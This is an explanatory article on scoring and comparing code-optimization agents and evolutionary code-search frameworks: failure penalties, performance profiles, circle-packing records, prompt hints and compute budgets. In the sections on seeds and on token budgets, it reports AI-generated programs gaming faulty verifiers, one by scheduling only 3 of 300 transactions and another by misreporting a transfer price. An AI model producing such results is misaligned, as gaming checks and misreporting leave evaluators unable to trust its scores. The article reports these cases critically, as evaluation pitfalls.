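*Accelerate Bench* counts a wrong program as a speedup of 1, as if the user had rejected it and kept the old one. Its main score is the average share of running time saved, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean speedup. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 67.4% to Claude Opus 5.5's 59.4%, but Opus has the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94 to 3.83. Three of Opus's runs count as failures because the provider's safety filters stopped them. If Opus had matched Sonnet on those tasks, it would still have trailed with 65.2%.

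Another option is to leave failures out. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 722 code-optimization tasks, uses the geometric mean over solved tasks only. This can penalise an agent for solving more tasks. If agent B failed a fifth task, its mean would stay at 2, but if it solved the task with a speedup of 1.1, its mean would fall to 1.77. Budanaz and colleagues therefore report the success rate separately, and when they test a change to an agent, they compare speeds only on tasks the agent solved both with and without the change.

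SWE-fficiency has a much harsher rule. It scores each task as the agent's speedup divided by the developer's, and a failed patch counts as leaving the code unchanged, so a failure scores 1/500 if the developer made the code 500 times faster. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the task scores, with a minimum of 0.001 per task. An agent that matched the developers on 497 of the 498 tasks and got 0.001 on the last would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

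Chen and colleagues found that an agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines its score. When they raised the minimum to 0.5, six of eight agents changed rank, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. The official SWE-fficiency and GSO rankings disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of these agents. Applying a GSO-style pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results reduces this to 6, so the disagreement seems to come partly from the scoring rule and partly from the tasks. A severe penalty for failure may be right for code that people will use without checking, but a reader who sees only the final score can't tell a generally weak agent from a strong one with a few very bad results.

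### Different tasks and different runs

Zhang's 95% confidence intervals show how much an average depends on the choice of instances. To calculate one for the 39 instances with generated references, a program draws 39 of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. Opus's average of 2.43 has an interval from 1.52 to 4.10, while Astra's 1.76 has one from 1.43 to 2.30. Opus's interval is so wide largely because about 36% of the random samples miss the code that scored 27, and about a quarter include it more than once.

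An agent's results also vary from run to run. Budanaz and colleagues repeated identical runs 20 times on four tasks. On one of them, Qwen3.8-27B used four different algorithms, and its speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. They calculate that the smallest speed difference an experiment can reliably detect with one run on each of 40 tasks is about 1.3 to 2 times.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise but does not remove it. On *Accelerate Bench*, rescoring the same programs changed an agent's score by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). Scores from fresh runs varied by 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Sonnet led Opus by 8 points, but uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone gives that lead an interval of 0.0 to 17.3, so it is fairly weak evidence that Sonnet is better. More runs would not narrow the interval much, because it mainly reflects having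 only 32 tasks.

### Performance profiles

Numerical optimization has an alternative to a single average. Dolan and Moré introduced performance profiles in 2002, and *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts them among the most widely used tools in the field. For each task, one divides a program's running time by the fastest time any competitor achieved. The profile is then

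ρ(τ) = (number of tasks with a ratio of at most τ) / (number of tasks).

At τ = 1, this is the share of tasks on which the program was the fastest. At τ = 2, it is the share on which the program took no more than twice as long as the fastest. For agents A and B from the earlier example, the profile is:

| Within this factor of the fastest | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
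| 50 | 100% | 100% |

B is usually faster than A, but never more than twice as fast, and in one case it takes 50 times as long.

Profiles need no penalty value for failed tasks. A failed task never counts as within any factor of the best, so a program's curve levels off at its success rate. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of profiles. Profiles also limit the effect of outliers, since changing the result on one of n tasks can move a curve by at most 1/n at any point.

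Dolan and Moré compared four optimization programs on problems in optimal control and parameter estimation. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of the problems. MINOS took at most 4.3 times as long as the fastest program on three quarters of them, while the corresponding figure for LOQO was 13.9 times. SNOPT was the fastest less often than either but solved over 90% of the problems. The best choice therefore depends on whether a user cares most about having the fastest program, avoiding long delays or getting an answer at all.

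A performance profile does not always produce a ranking, because the agents' curves can cross. Each curve also depends on which agents are compared, since a new agent that sets faster times can lower the other curves. Plotting fast_p for every value of p gives a similar curve without this dependence, because the reference stays fixed.

### Choosing a summary

Nematallah suggests first identifying the quantity that matters to the user, then asking whether absolute or relative changes in it matter more. Someone who runs a fixed set of programs every night wants to save hours, while someone comparing agents for unknown future work may care more about typical percentage gains.

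| Question | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| How much sooner will a fixed set of jobs finish? | Ratio of total running times |
| How large are the proportional gains on equally important tasks? | Geometric mean, with the success rate beside it |
| How often does an agent meet a fixed requirement? | Pass rate |
| How close does an agent come to strong references? | Arithmetic mean of relative quality, capped at 1 |
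| How would an agent have placed in human contests? | Average performance based on rank |
| How often is an agent near the best, and how far behind is it otherwise? | Performance profile |

For the Endless Exam, the average on the 30 published records is a better measure of how close a model comes to the mathematical literature than the overall total. The total also includes how far the model beats Zhang's generated references.

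## Circle packing and other problems shared by code-search frameworks

Developers of evolutionary code-search frameworks usually report results on a few well-known problems separately instead of combining them into a total. Nearly all of their papers include the problem of packing 26 non-overlapping circles, which can differ in size, into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

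An answer consists of 78 numbers: a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ for each circle. The verifier confirms that xᵢ and yᵢ lie between rᵢ and 1 − rᵢ, which keeps the circle inside the square. It then checks that each of the 325 pairs satisfies

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ.

A decent answer needs no search. In a 5×5 grid of circles with radius 0.1, the radii sum to 2.5. A 26th circle of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, fits in the gap between four neighbouring circles and brings the sum to 2.541. The best known sum, about 2.636, is only 3.7% higher.

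### Why so many frameworks report it

AlphaEvolve made this problem popular. Google DeepMind reported a sum of 2.63586276, up from a previous best of 2.634. People who built open versions of the system needed to show that theirs worked as well, and this problem had a published result to aim for and took about a minute to test.

Asankhaya Sharma's OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, came with a verifier and prompts for the task, which later teams reused. Their frameworks differ mainly in how they organise the search. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) aims to reduce the number of programs a search has to test. It gives priority to revising programs that score well and have few descendants, filters out near-copies, and learns which of several language models tends to produce the largest improvements.

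In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) use a single small open model and store up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve. They can also train the model by reinforcement learning during the search. A model in training could learn to repeat its best program, so they penalise any copy of a stored one. *CodeEvolve* evolves the prompts along with the programs. In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a layer that can run on top of OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve. The layer stores a short description of each program's strategy, groups similar strategies, and steers the model away from groups that have stopped improving.

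### From two rings to a numerical optimizer

A run begins with a crude program. ThetaEvolve's starting program puts a circle in the middle of the square, arranges others in two rings around it, and shrinks any that overlap. The radii sum to 0.9598, far below the 2.541 of the simple grid.

The later programs treat all 78 numbers as unknowns instead of fixing the positions in advance. They pass these numbers to a numerical optimizer, usually SLSQP (sequential least squares programming) from the SciPy library. At each step, SLSQP replaces the problem with a simpler approximation that is accurate near the current layout, solves that, and moves towards the solution. The circles shift and grow together until no small change improves the layout, so the result depends heavily on the starting layout, as with hill-climbing.

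ThetaEvolve's best program starts from a hexagonal pattern and finds its packing in about 3 seconds. ShinkaEvolve's program starts from a spiral, with some circles in the corners and along the edges. It combines SLSQP with simulated annealing, and escapes poor layouts by moving individual circles or rotating whole rings. Wang and colleagues give its running time as about 75 seconds.

Lange and colleagues describe three phases in their run of 150 programs. The sum of the radii rose quickly as the models found better ways to set them, then more slowly as the models introduced constrained optimization. In the last phase, the programs refined their best packings through repeated restarts.

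Saving intermediate programs can greatly reduce the number of attempts a framework needs. Suppose the final program needs four improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one. It would find all four at once in about one of every 100 million attempts. If the framework saves each improvement and builds on it, the model needs about 400 attempts on average. Wang and colleagues make a more general version of this argument and support it with an experiment. They trained a small model to improve a program, always beginning from the same starting version. It did worse than a copy without this training that could build on earlier results.

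The problem is still hard for a weak model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 2.5225 even with training during the search, less than the grid with one extra circle. An 8-billion-parameter model matched the best known results.

### Records and tolerances

In a good packing, most neighbouring circles touch, so a rounding error in the last digit can make two of them overlap. Some verifiers therefore accept violations up to a set tolerance. OpenEvolve's is 0.000001, while AlphaEvolve's verifier accepts no overlap.

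| Result | Sum of radii | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | None |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 2.635983099 | 0.000001 |
| The same packing with slightly smaller circles | 2.635982839 | None |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run with an exact verifier | 2.63597770931127 | None |
| ThetaEvolve, highest score during the search | 2.6359857 | 0.000001 |
| ThetaEvolve, with slightly smaller circles | 2.63598308 | None |

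Shrinking the circles turns a packing that uses the tolerance into an exact one. If no violation exceeds 0.000001, subtracting 0.000001 from every radius removes all violations and lowers the sum of the radii by 26 × 0.000001 = 0.000026. A score that uses this tolerance can therefore exceed that of the best exact packing by at most 0.000026.

ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, more than four times as much, so the improvement is real, although it adds only 0.005% to the sum. The packings also seem to differ in shape, since AlphaEvolve's is almost symmetric and ThetaEvolve's, which looks very similar to ShinkaEvolve's, is not.

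The gaps between the later records are much smaller. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues list ShinkaEvolve at 2.63598283 and their own system at 2.63598308. That lead of 0.00000025 is about a hundredth of what the tolerance can add to a score. Elsewhere in the paper, they give ShinkaEvolve's record as 2.635983283, which would put ShinkaEvolve ahead. ThetaEvolve's 2.6359857 is further ahead, but it drops to 2.6359831 if each radius shrinks by 0.0000001.

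The papers also disagree about the tolerance in ShinkaEvolve's main run, which Lange and colleagues give as 0.000001 and Wang and colleagues as 0.0000001. The final packing would have passed with either tolerance. Lange and colleagues made it exact by reducing each radius by 0.00000001, so before that no two circles can have overlapped by more than twice that amount.

Their separate run with an exact verifier had to test more programs and reached a slightly lower result, though still above AlphaEvolve's. They conclude that searching with a lenient verifier and correcting the answer afterwards can be better.

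A record that improves on the previous one only in the seventh decimal place is weak evidence that one framework searches better than another, because the difference may only reflect how precisely each program refined the same arrangement. To claim a new packing, a team would need to show that it passes an exact verifier and that its circles are arranged differently.

### Hints in the prompts

The prompts in ThetaEvolve, which closely follow OpenEvolve's, help the model considerably by giving a target of 2.635 and attributing it to AlphaEvolve. When a model's program has reached 2.60, the target shows that a better packing exists and roughly how much better it is. AlphaEvolve could not have had this help, because nobody yet knew that 2.63586 was possible.

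The prompts also suggest hexagonal patterns, circles of different sizes, larger circles near the centre, and circles in the corners. They say that perfect symmetry may not be best, call the optimization routine "critically important", and mention that SciPy has useful functions for it. The main elements of ThetaEvolve's best program, a hexagonal starting pattern and a SciPy optimizer, were therefore already in the prompts, though the model still had to write working code.

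OpenEvolve prompts in two stages, first for a good fixed arrangement and then for a search program that can start from it. ThetaEvolve mixes the two, using a prompt for a fixed arrangement 30% of the time and one that encourages new approaches and better optimization the other 70%.

For three other problems, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 to suggest improvements or summarise ideas from earlier research, then added their responses to the prompts. One prompt includes a formula for a function described there as highly successful. Georgiev and colleagues had already found with AlphaEvolve that such advice can change the final result considerably.

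These hints do not spoil a comparison in which every system gets the same prompt, such as ThetaEvolve's runs with and without training. They matter more when readers compare scores from different papers, or take a good packing as proof that a model came up with the method by itself. (A model with web access might not need a method at all, since it could look for the coordinates of a record packing.)

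### When every method reaches the same value

By October 2026, the best scores of leading frameworks on the problem were too close to tell apart. Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*. Their own, CoCoEvolve, uses a coding agent that can search the history of earlier attempts and test a change before submitting it. The others were OpenEvolve; GEPA, which asks a model to learn from a record of what went wrong; and AdaEvolve, which adjusts its search when progress stalls.

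All four reached 2.63598 with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the programs, so Yoo and colleagues treat the problem only as a control and not as a win for CoCoEvolve.

How quickly a method reaches that value could still be informative, but single runs are a poor guide. In the runs that Yoo and colleagues plot, GEPA reached it at iteration 8, CoCoEvolve at 24, AdaEvolve at 91 and OpenEvolve at 111, past the shared limit of 100. Yet across repeated runs, GEPA had the lowest average score and OpenEvolve the highest. GEPA's average and spread are consistent with two runs at 2.636 and one at about 2.53, which is worse than the simple grid.

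The result also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, AdaEvolve's best sum was 2.63431. In *CodeEvolve*'s tests with a small open model, the best of three ShinkaEvolve runs reached 2.61551.

The methods' average scores still differed on a Heilbronn problem with 13 points. The score is the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three points, divided by the area of the convex hull of all 13. The best published score is 0.0309.

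| Method | 26 circles, Claude Sonnet 5 | Heilbronn, Claude Sonnet 5 | Heilbronn, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.63598 | 0.02775 | 0.02483 |
| GEPA | 2.60218 | 0.03018 | 0.02607 |
| AdaEvolve | 2.63329 | 0.02913 | 0.02353 |
| CoCoEvolve | 2.63542 | 0.03066 | 0.02544 |

With Claude Sonnet 5, the highest Heilbronn average is about 10% above the lowest, compared with 1.3% for circle packing. But CoCoEvolve's lead over GEPA depends on late recoveries in two of its three runs, which spent most of their budget near 0.028. At iteration 75, one of these runs switched from SciPy's general-purpose solvers to CMA-ES, a method that uses its most successful random steps to choose which directions to try next, and it finished at 0.03078. According to Yoo and colleagues, if only one of the two runs had recovered, CoCoEvolve's average would have been about 0.0297, below GEPA's. With GPT-5.6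 Terra, GEPA came first.

A tie at 2.63598 shows that a framework can get a model to combine a standard optimizer with good starting layouts. The many ties also make it plausible that no better packing is easy to find, though they do not prove that this one is optimal. They are weaker evidence than ties between independently built systems would be, because several of the systems share prompts, a starting program and an optimizer.

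Luo and colleagues also compare how early and how cheaply each method reaches a good packing. Their largest gains came on tasks that involve improving computer systems, which allow several quite different strategies.

### The other shared problems

Most of the other shared problems also come from AlphaEvolve. The table compares its results with the best that *CodeEvolve* and Wang and colleagues report for their own systems.

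| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | Best open result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a unit square: sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 (CodeEvolve) |
| 21 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4: sum of radii | Higher | 2.36583 | 2.36583 (CodeEvolve) |
| 11 hexagons with sides of 1 in a larger hexagon: its side length | Lower | 3.93009 | 3.93794 (CodeEvolve) |
| 12 hexagons, same task | Lower | 3.94191 | 4.00001 (CodeEvolve) |
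| 16 points in a plane: largest distance divided by smallest, squared | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88923 (CodeEvolve) |
| 14 points in space, same ratio | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16579 (CodeEvolve) |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50316 | 1.50313 (ThetaEvolve) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.96102 | 0.94690 (ThetaEvolve) |

Papers can score the same problem differently. For example, Yoo and colleagues divide the smallest distance by the largest, so a result reported elsewhere as 4.1658 on the 14-point problem appears as 0.24005 in their paper.

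AlphaEvolve and the open systems got nearly the same results on the circle and distance problems. The open systems did worse on the hexagon problems and the second autocorrelation inequality.

The first autocorrelation inequality can be explained with random numbers. Someone chooses a probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, draws two numbers from it independently, and adds them. The goal is to make the peak of the sum's distribution as low as possible. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the peak would be 1 if the sum were spread evenly. If the two numbers are spread evenly instead, the sum's distribution is a triangle with a peak of 2. AlphaEvolve found a distribution with 600 steps that lowers the sum's peak to 1.5032. Mathematicians have proved that the peak cannot go below 1.28, so a much lower peak may be possible.

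ThetaEvolve's slightly lower figure of 1.50313 came from a run that started with AlphaEvolve's solution and mostly made small adjustments to it. Without that solution, the system reached 1.5068, which still beat the best human result of 1.5097 and is better evidence of what the system can find by itself.

A third autocorrelation inequality had a faulty verifier. Here the chosen function can take negative values, and the score should depend on the largest absolute value of its autoconvolution, the curve that gave the distribution of the sum in the previous example. AlphaEvolve's code found the largest value first and then took its absolute value. If the curve ranged from −5 to 3, the correct code would use 5, but AlphaEvolve's would use 3. Wang and colleagues found that the function for which AlphaEvolve reported 1.4557 scores substantially worse under the correct formula. They corrected their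 own verifier and reached 1.4930, which looks worse than AlphaEvolve's score but isn't comparable with it because the two were computed with different formulas.

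## Comparing agents that spend different amounts of compute

An agent that makes more attempts will usually get a higher best score, even if it is no better at the task. Suppose each of an agent's attempts is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. A single attempt averages 0.5, but the best of k attempts averages k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 for four attempts. A second agent that always scores 0.7 beats the first agent's average if each gets one attempt, but falls below it if each gets four. Readers therefore cannot rank two agents by their best scores without knowing how much compute each agent used.

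Published budgets range from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidate programs in a single ThetaEvolve run, according to *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026). Many papers also report only the best result from an unstated number of runs.

When scores are noisy, picking the highest-scoring of many candidates also exaggerates how good that candidate is. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), several search methods designed small programs that query a language model repeatedly to answer competition mathematics questions. Each search kept the program that did best on 30 questions, asked three times each. On the next year's questions, the accuracy of these programs fell by more than 10%, while that of majority voting over several answers fell by about 5%. The chosen programs also did worse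 when rerun on the original questions, so part of their recorded accuracy had been luck.

### Units of budget

A budget can limit several things, and each choice helps some designs.

| Unit | What it ignores | Designs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals (candidate programs) | Length of prompts and reasoning | Methods that spend many tokens on each candidate |
| Evaluations | Tests the agent runs for itself | Agents that experiment before submitting |
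| Model calls | Number of programs per response | Methods that request several programs at once |
| Tokens | Size of the model, discounts for repeated text | Large, expensive models |
| Money | Waiting time | Cheap models and prompts that qualify for discounts |
| Wall-clock time | Total computation | Methods that run many attempts in parallel |

*TurboEvolve* (2026) has the model write several distinct programs in one response, so it gets more proposals from each call than a method that requests one at a time.

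An agent that needs fewer evaluations can still cost much more to run. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and run up to ten experiments of their own before each submission. In tests on two tasks with three models, the system matched OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 evaluations in five of the six combinations, although OpenEvolve had up to 180. But the experiments use tokens, and a bin-packing run with GLM-5.3-Flash cost $4.48, compared with $0.69 for OpenEvolve.

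It makes sense to compare agents by how much they use of whichever resource is scarce. Checking a circle packing costs almost nothing, so running the model accounts for most of the cost. In the experiment with mathematics questions, testing one candidate typically cost between $1 and $10, far more than writing it, so Gideoni and colleagues limited the number of evaluations.

Researchers who run open models can also estimate how much arithmetic a run uses. Xing and colleagues multiply twice the number of model parameters by the number of tokens processed, excluding cached prompt tokens. Larger Qwen3 models did better when all models made the same number of calls, but the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored almost the same on the problem of spreading 16 points evenly when they used the same amount of arithmetic.

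### Plain methods against ShinkaEvolve

In their main experiment, from February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues tested two methods that each fit in a single Python file. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in rounds of 20 programs. After the first round, each prompt includes three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully, along with their scores. The process restarts after ten rounds. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt.

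The team compared random sampling and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt with few hints. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. Both sampling methods were also faster because they can run many attempts in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

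On the ten lite problems of ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per method, random sampling and sequential sampling both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Random sampling beat AIDE on only two, which suggests that showing the model earlier attempts helps on these tasks.

Changing the search space made more difference than changing the search method. One of the nine problems asks for a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve built its functions from four standard terms and lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three tested methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves, allowing eight terms and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. With this change, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about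 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve found its known best packing in all three runs with its default circle-packing prompt, but in only one of three with few hints. The same default prompt made the plain methods worse, with sequential sampling, for example, falling from 2.6359 to 2.621. A shared prompt can therefore still favour the method it was written for.

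To compare methods at smaller budgets, the team used the stored programs from random sampling. If c of n programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 10 of 2,000 programs match and the budget pays for 200, the chance is about 65%.

The study's main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A poor setup is less likely to explain ShinkaEvolve's results, since the team tuned some of its settings and its lead author, Robert Lange, helped with the runs. The study also provides little evidence about large budgets. On the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, the plain methods placed 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593.

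### Seeds against iterations

A budget of 8,000 proposals allows either one long run or 40 independent runs, called seeds, of 200 iterations each. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026) studied this choice with OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, the last of which also evolves its own rule for choosing which programs to revise. It used five tasks: circle packing, a Heilbronn problem and three tasks from computer systems. The systems tasks were to schedule work on servers that run language models (PRISM), plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions (Cloudcast) and schedule database transactions.

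Each strategy ran on each task with 40 seeds of 200 iterations, all using GPT-5 mini. The team used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every number of seeds and iterations up to those limits, averaging over all possible choices of seeds. For example, if three seeds scored 1, 2 and 3, the best of two would be 2, 3 or 3, depending on the pair, which averages 2.67.

On two of the tasks, the number of seeds determined which strategy came first:

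| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 seed | Cloudcast, 40 seeds | Heilbronn, 1 seed | Heilbronn, 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

Higher scores are better. Cloudcast scores are in thousandths and Heilbronn scores are in hundredths. On Cloudcast, EvoX went from last to first. A strategy with erratic results, like the first agent in the example at the start of this section, gains more from extra seeds than a steady one does.

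The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. Running both for the same number of iterations would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

Each score for 40 seeds is the strategy's single best run, because there is only one way to choose 40 seeds out of 40. A fresh set of runs could therefore change the order of the strategies. On Heilbronn, EvoX leads AdaEvolve by only 0.7%. The study is stronger evidence that one seed is too few than that EvoX is the best strategy on these tasks.

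Running more seeds also gives an agent more chances to find a fault in the verifier. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored 21,277, more than four times the best score from either of the other strategies, by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. Oved and colleagues kept this score so that their results would be comparable with earlier work, which makes the ranking on that task nearly meaningless.

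### Counting tokens instead of proposals

In October, the same team examined both the faulty scores and the unit of budget in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They replayed 600 runs covering the same strategies and tasks, and totaled the tokens each run had used before it found each program. They compared the strategies with independent sampling, for which they had 8,000 attempts per task.

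An average proposal took about 23,000 tokens in OpenEvolve, 27,000 in EvoX and 34,000 in AdaEvolve. An independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt contains only the task description. An evolutionary prompt also includes the program to revise and some earlier ones, and these programs grow during the run. Giving both approaches the same number of proposals therefore gave evolution roughly six times as many tokens.

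The team then gave both sides equal tokens and reran the leading programs to check whether they had done the whole task. On transaction scheduling, this check cut AdaEvolve's advantage from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. On Cloudcast, it removed a top EvoX program that had misreported its transfer price. The two studies appear to share their runs, so the September study's Cloudcast ranking may also be partly due to a faulty score.

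After these corrections, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on Heilbronn, evolution won by 23% to 28%. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's at equal tokens, as a range across the three strategies. It includes the team's tests with two other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
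|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | Not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | Not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | Not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | Not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

Evolution's average advantage was 30% with Gemini and 7% with GPT-5 mini. On Cloudcast, evolution would appear worth using with one model but not with the other.

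Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. With the faulty programs removed, the average advantage with GPT-5 mini was only 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. Extra samples had little effect because sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised its score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

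Nor is 5% always a small margin. On circle packing, a 4% advantage can be the difference between a simple grid and a record.

The comparison also stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the samples ran out. This covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, whose scores were still rising, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds.

### Evidence that search helps

Evolution has a clearer advantage over repeated prompting in other experiments. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for managing mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts, while all three evolutionary variants kept improving. However, the comparison matched the number of proposals, so evolution may have used more tokens.

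That objection applies less to Xing and colleagues' results. Their simplest method repeatedly revises the best program so far, and the compute for a given number of calls varied by less than 15% however they divided the calls between rounds. With 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, revision beat independent sampling on circle packing by 0.119, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. This somewhat overstates revision's advantage, because it uses whichever division of the calls turned out best. Still, it suggests that feedback can be useful without the long prompts that made proposals so expensive in the October study.

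The case for more elaborate search designs is weaker. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million proposals. Its baseline also repeatedly revises the best program. No design was reliably better across the 12 combinations, and the full OpenEvolve designs ranked last.

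Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with various designs and cut these to five, then two, then one at set points, using no more compute than five full runs. In simulations based on their stored runs, this scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline.

Letting the model think longer about each program may also help. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) gave each system 40 million tokens for circle packing and got higher scores from fewer, more carefully developed programs. Comparing the systems at an equal number of proposals would have hidden the extra tokens spent on each program. The finding comes from a single problem, though.

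### Plotting score against cost

Plotting each agent's best score so far against its cumulative cost lets readers compare agents at every budget instead of just one. Suppose two agents both score 0 until they have spent $1. Agent A then reaches 0.8 and never improves. Agent B reaches 0.5 at $1, 0.7 at $2 and 0.9 at $4. A is ahead at budgets of at least $1 but less than $4, and B is ahead at $4 or more.

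Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, summarise such a curve by the area under it, which they call the budget-aware area under the curve:

BA-AUC(B) = ∫₀ᴮ q(c) dc,

where q(c) is the best score after spending c, and B is the budget. If a run ends early, its last score counts until B. If it overspends, nothing after B counts.

With a budget of $5, agent A's area is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and agent B's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. With $10, A has 7.2 and B has 7.3. B overtakes A in final score at $4 but doesn't catch up in area until $9, because the area also counts early progress. The area therefore suits a user who might stop at any time. Someone who will spend the whole $5 is better off with B, despite its smaller area.

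The two measures also rank methods differently in real results. In Chen and colleagues' circle-packing test with GPT-5.6 models and a $2 budget, EvoX had the second-highest average final score of five methods but the smallest area. Their own system, FrugalEvo, came first on both measures. It uses an expensive model to suggest strategies and a cheap one to write the code, while the other methods used only the expensive model.

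Some of FrugalEvo's advantage comes from using a cheaper model. On a signal-processing task, FrugalEvo averaged 0.778 with both models, 0.749 with only the cheaper one, and 0.685 with only the expensive one, which is below AdaEvolve's 0.720. Comparing agents on a fixed money budget is reasonable if the question is what a user can get for $2, but the scores then reflect the choice of models as well as the quality of the search.

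### Repeated runs and significance tests

Peng and colleagues ran each method five times per task and model, and used the Mann–Whitney test to compare final scores. This test ranks the ten scores from two methods together and calculates how often chance would separate the two groups at least as clearly. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and only two of them put all of one group's scores above the other's. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

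With three runs per method, as in the FrugalEvo experiments, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scores between two methods. The smallest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test is 2/20, or 0.1. Even if every run of one method beat every run of the other, the difference would not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

On both tasks and with all three models, AgenticEvolve had better average final scores than both OpenEvolve and a version of itself without experiments. Nine of the 12 differences were significant. The version without experiments never differed significantly from OpenEvolve, which suggests that the experiments caused most of the gain.

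But these tests compare completed runs, which had different costs. On a factory-scheduling task, AgenticEvolve led after about ten evaluations with every model. At equal cost, the version without experiments led at first, because it made several quick improvements while AgenticEvolve was still running experiments that added to its cost. With two of the models, AgenticEvolve caught up only after it had cost more than the other version's entire run.

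Testing many methods creates another best-of-many problem. If 30 designs were all exactly as good as the baseline, we would still expect one or two to pass a test at the 0.05 level. Gupta and colleagues' best design had a p-value of 0.023, but this rose to 0.678 after they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

### Equal money or equal tokens

Which method is cheaper can depend on token prices. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash both cost $0.15 per million tokens of new input. For cached input, which the provider has already processed, DeepSeek cost $0.003 per million tokens and GLM cost $0.03. AgenticEvolve resends its growing conversation with every request, so 99% of its input is cached. On bin packing with DeepSeek, it cost about a third as much as OpenEvolve ($1.08 against $3.06), but with GLM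 it cost more than six times as much as OpenEvolve.

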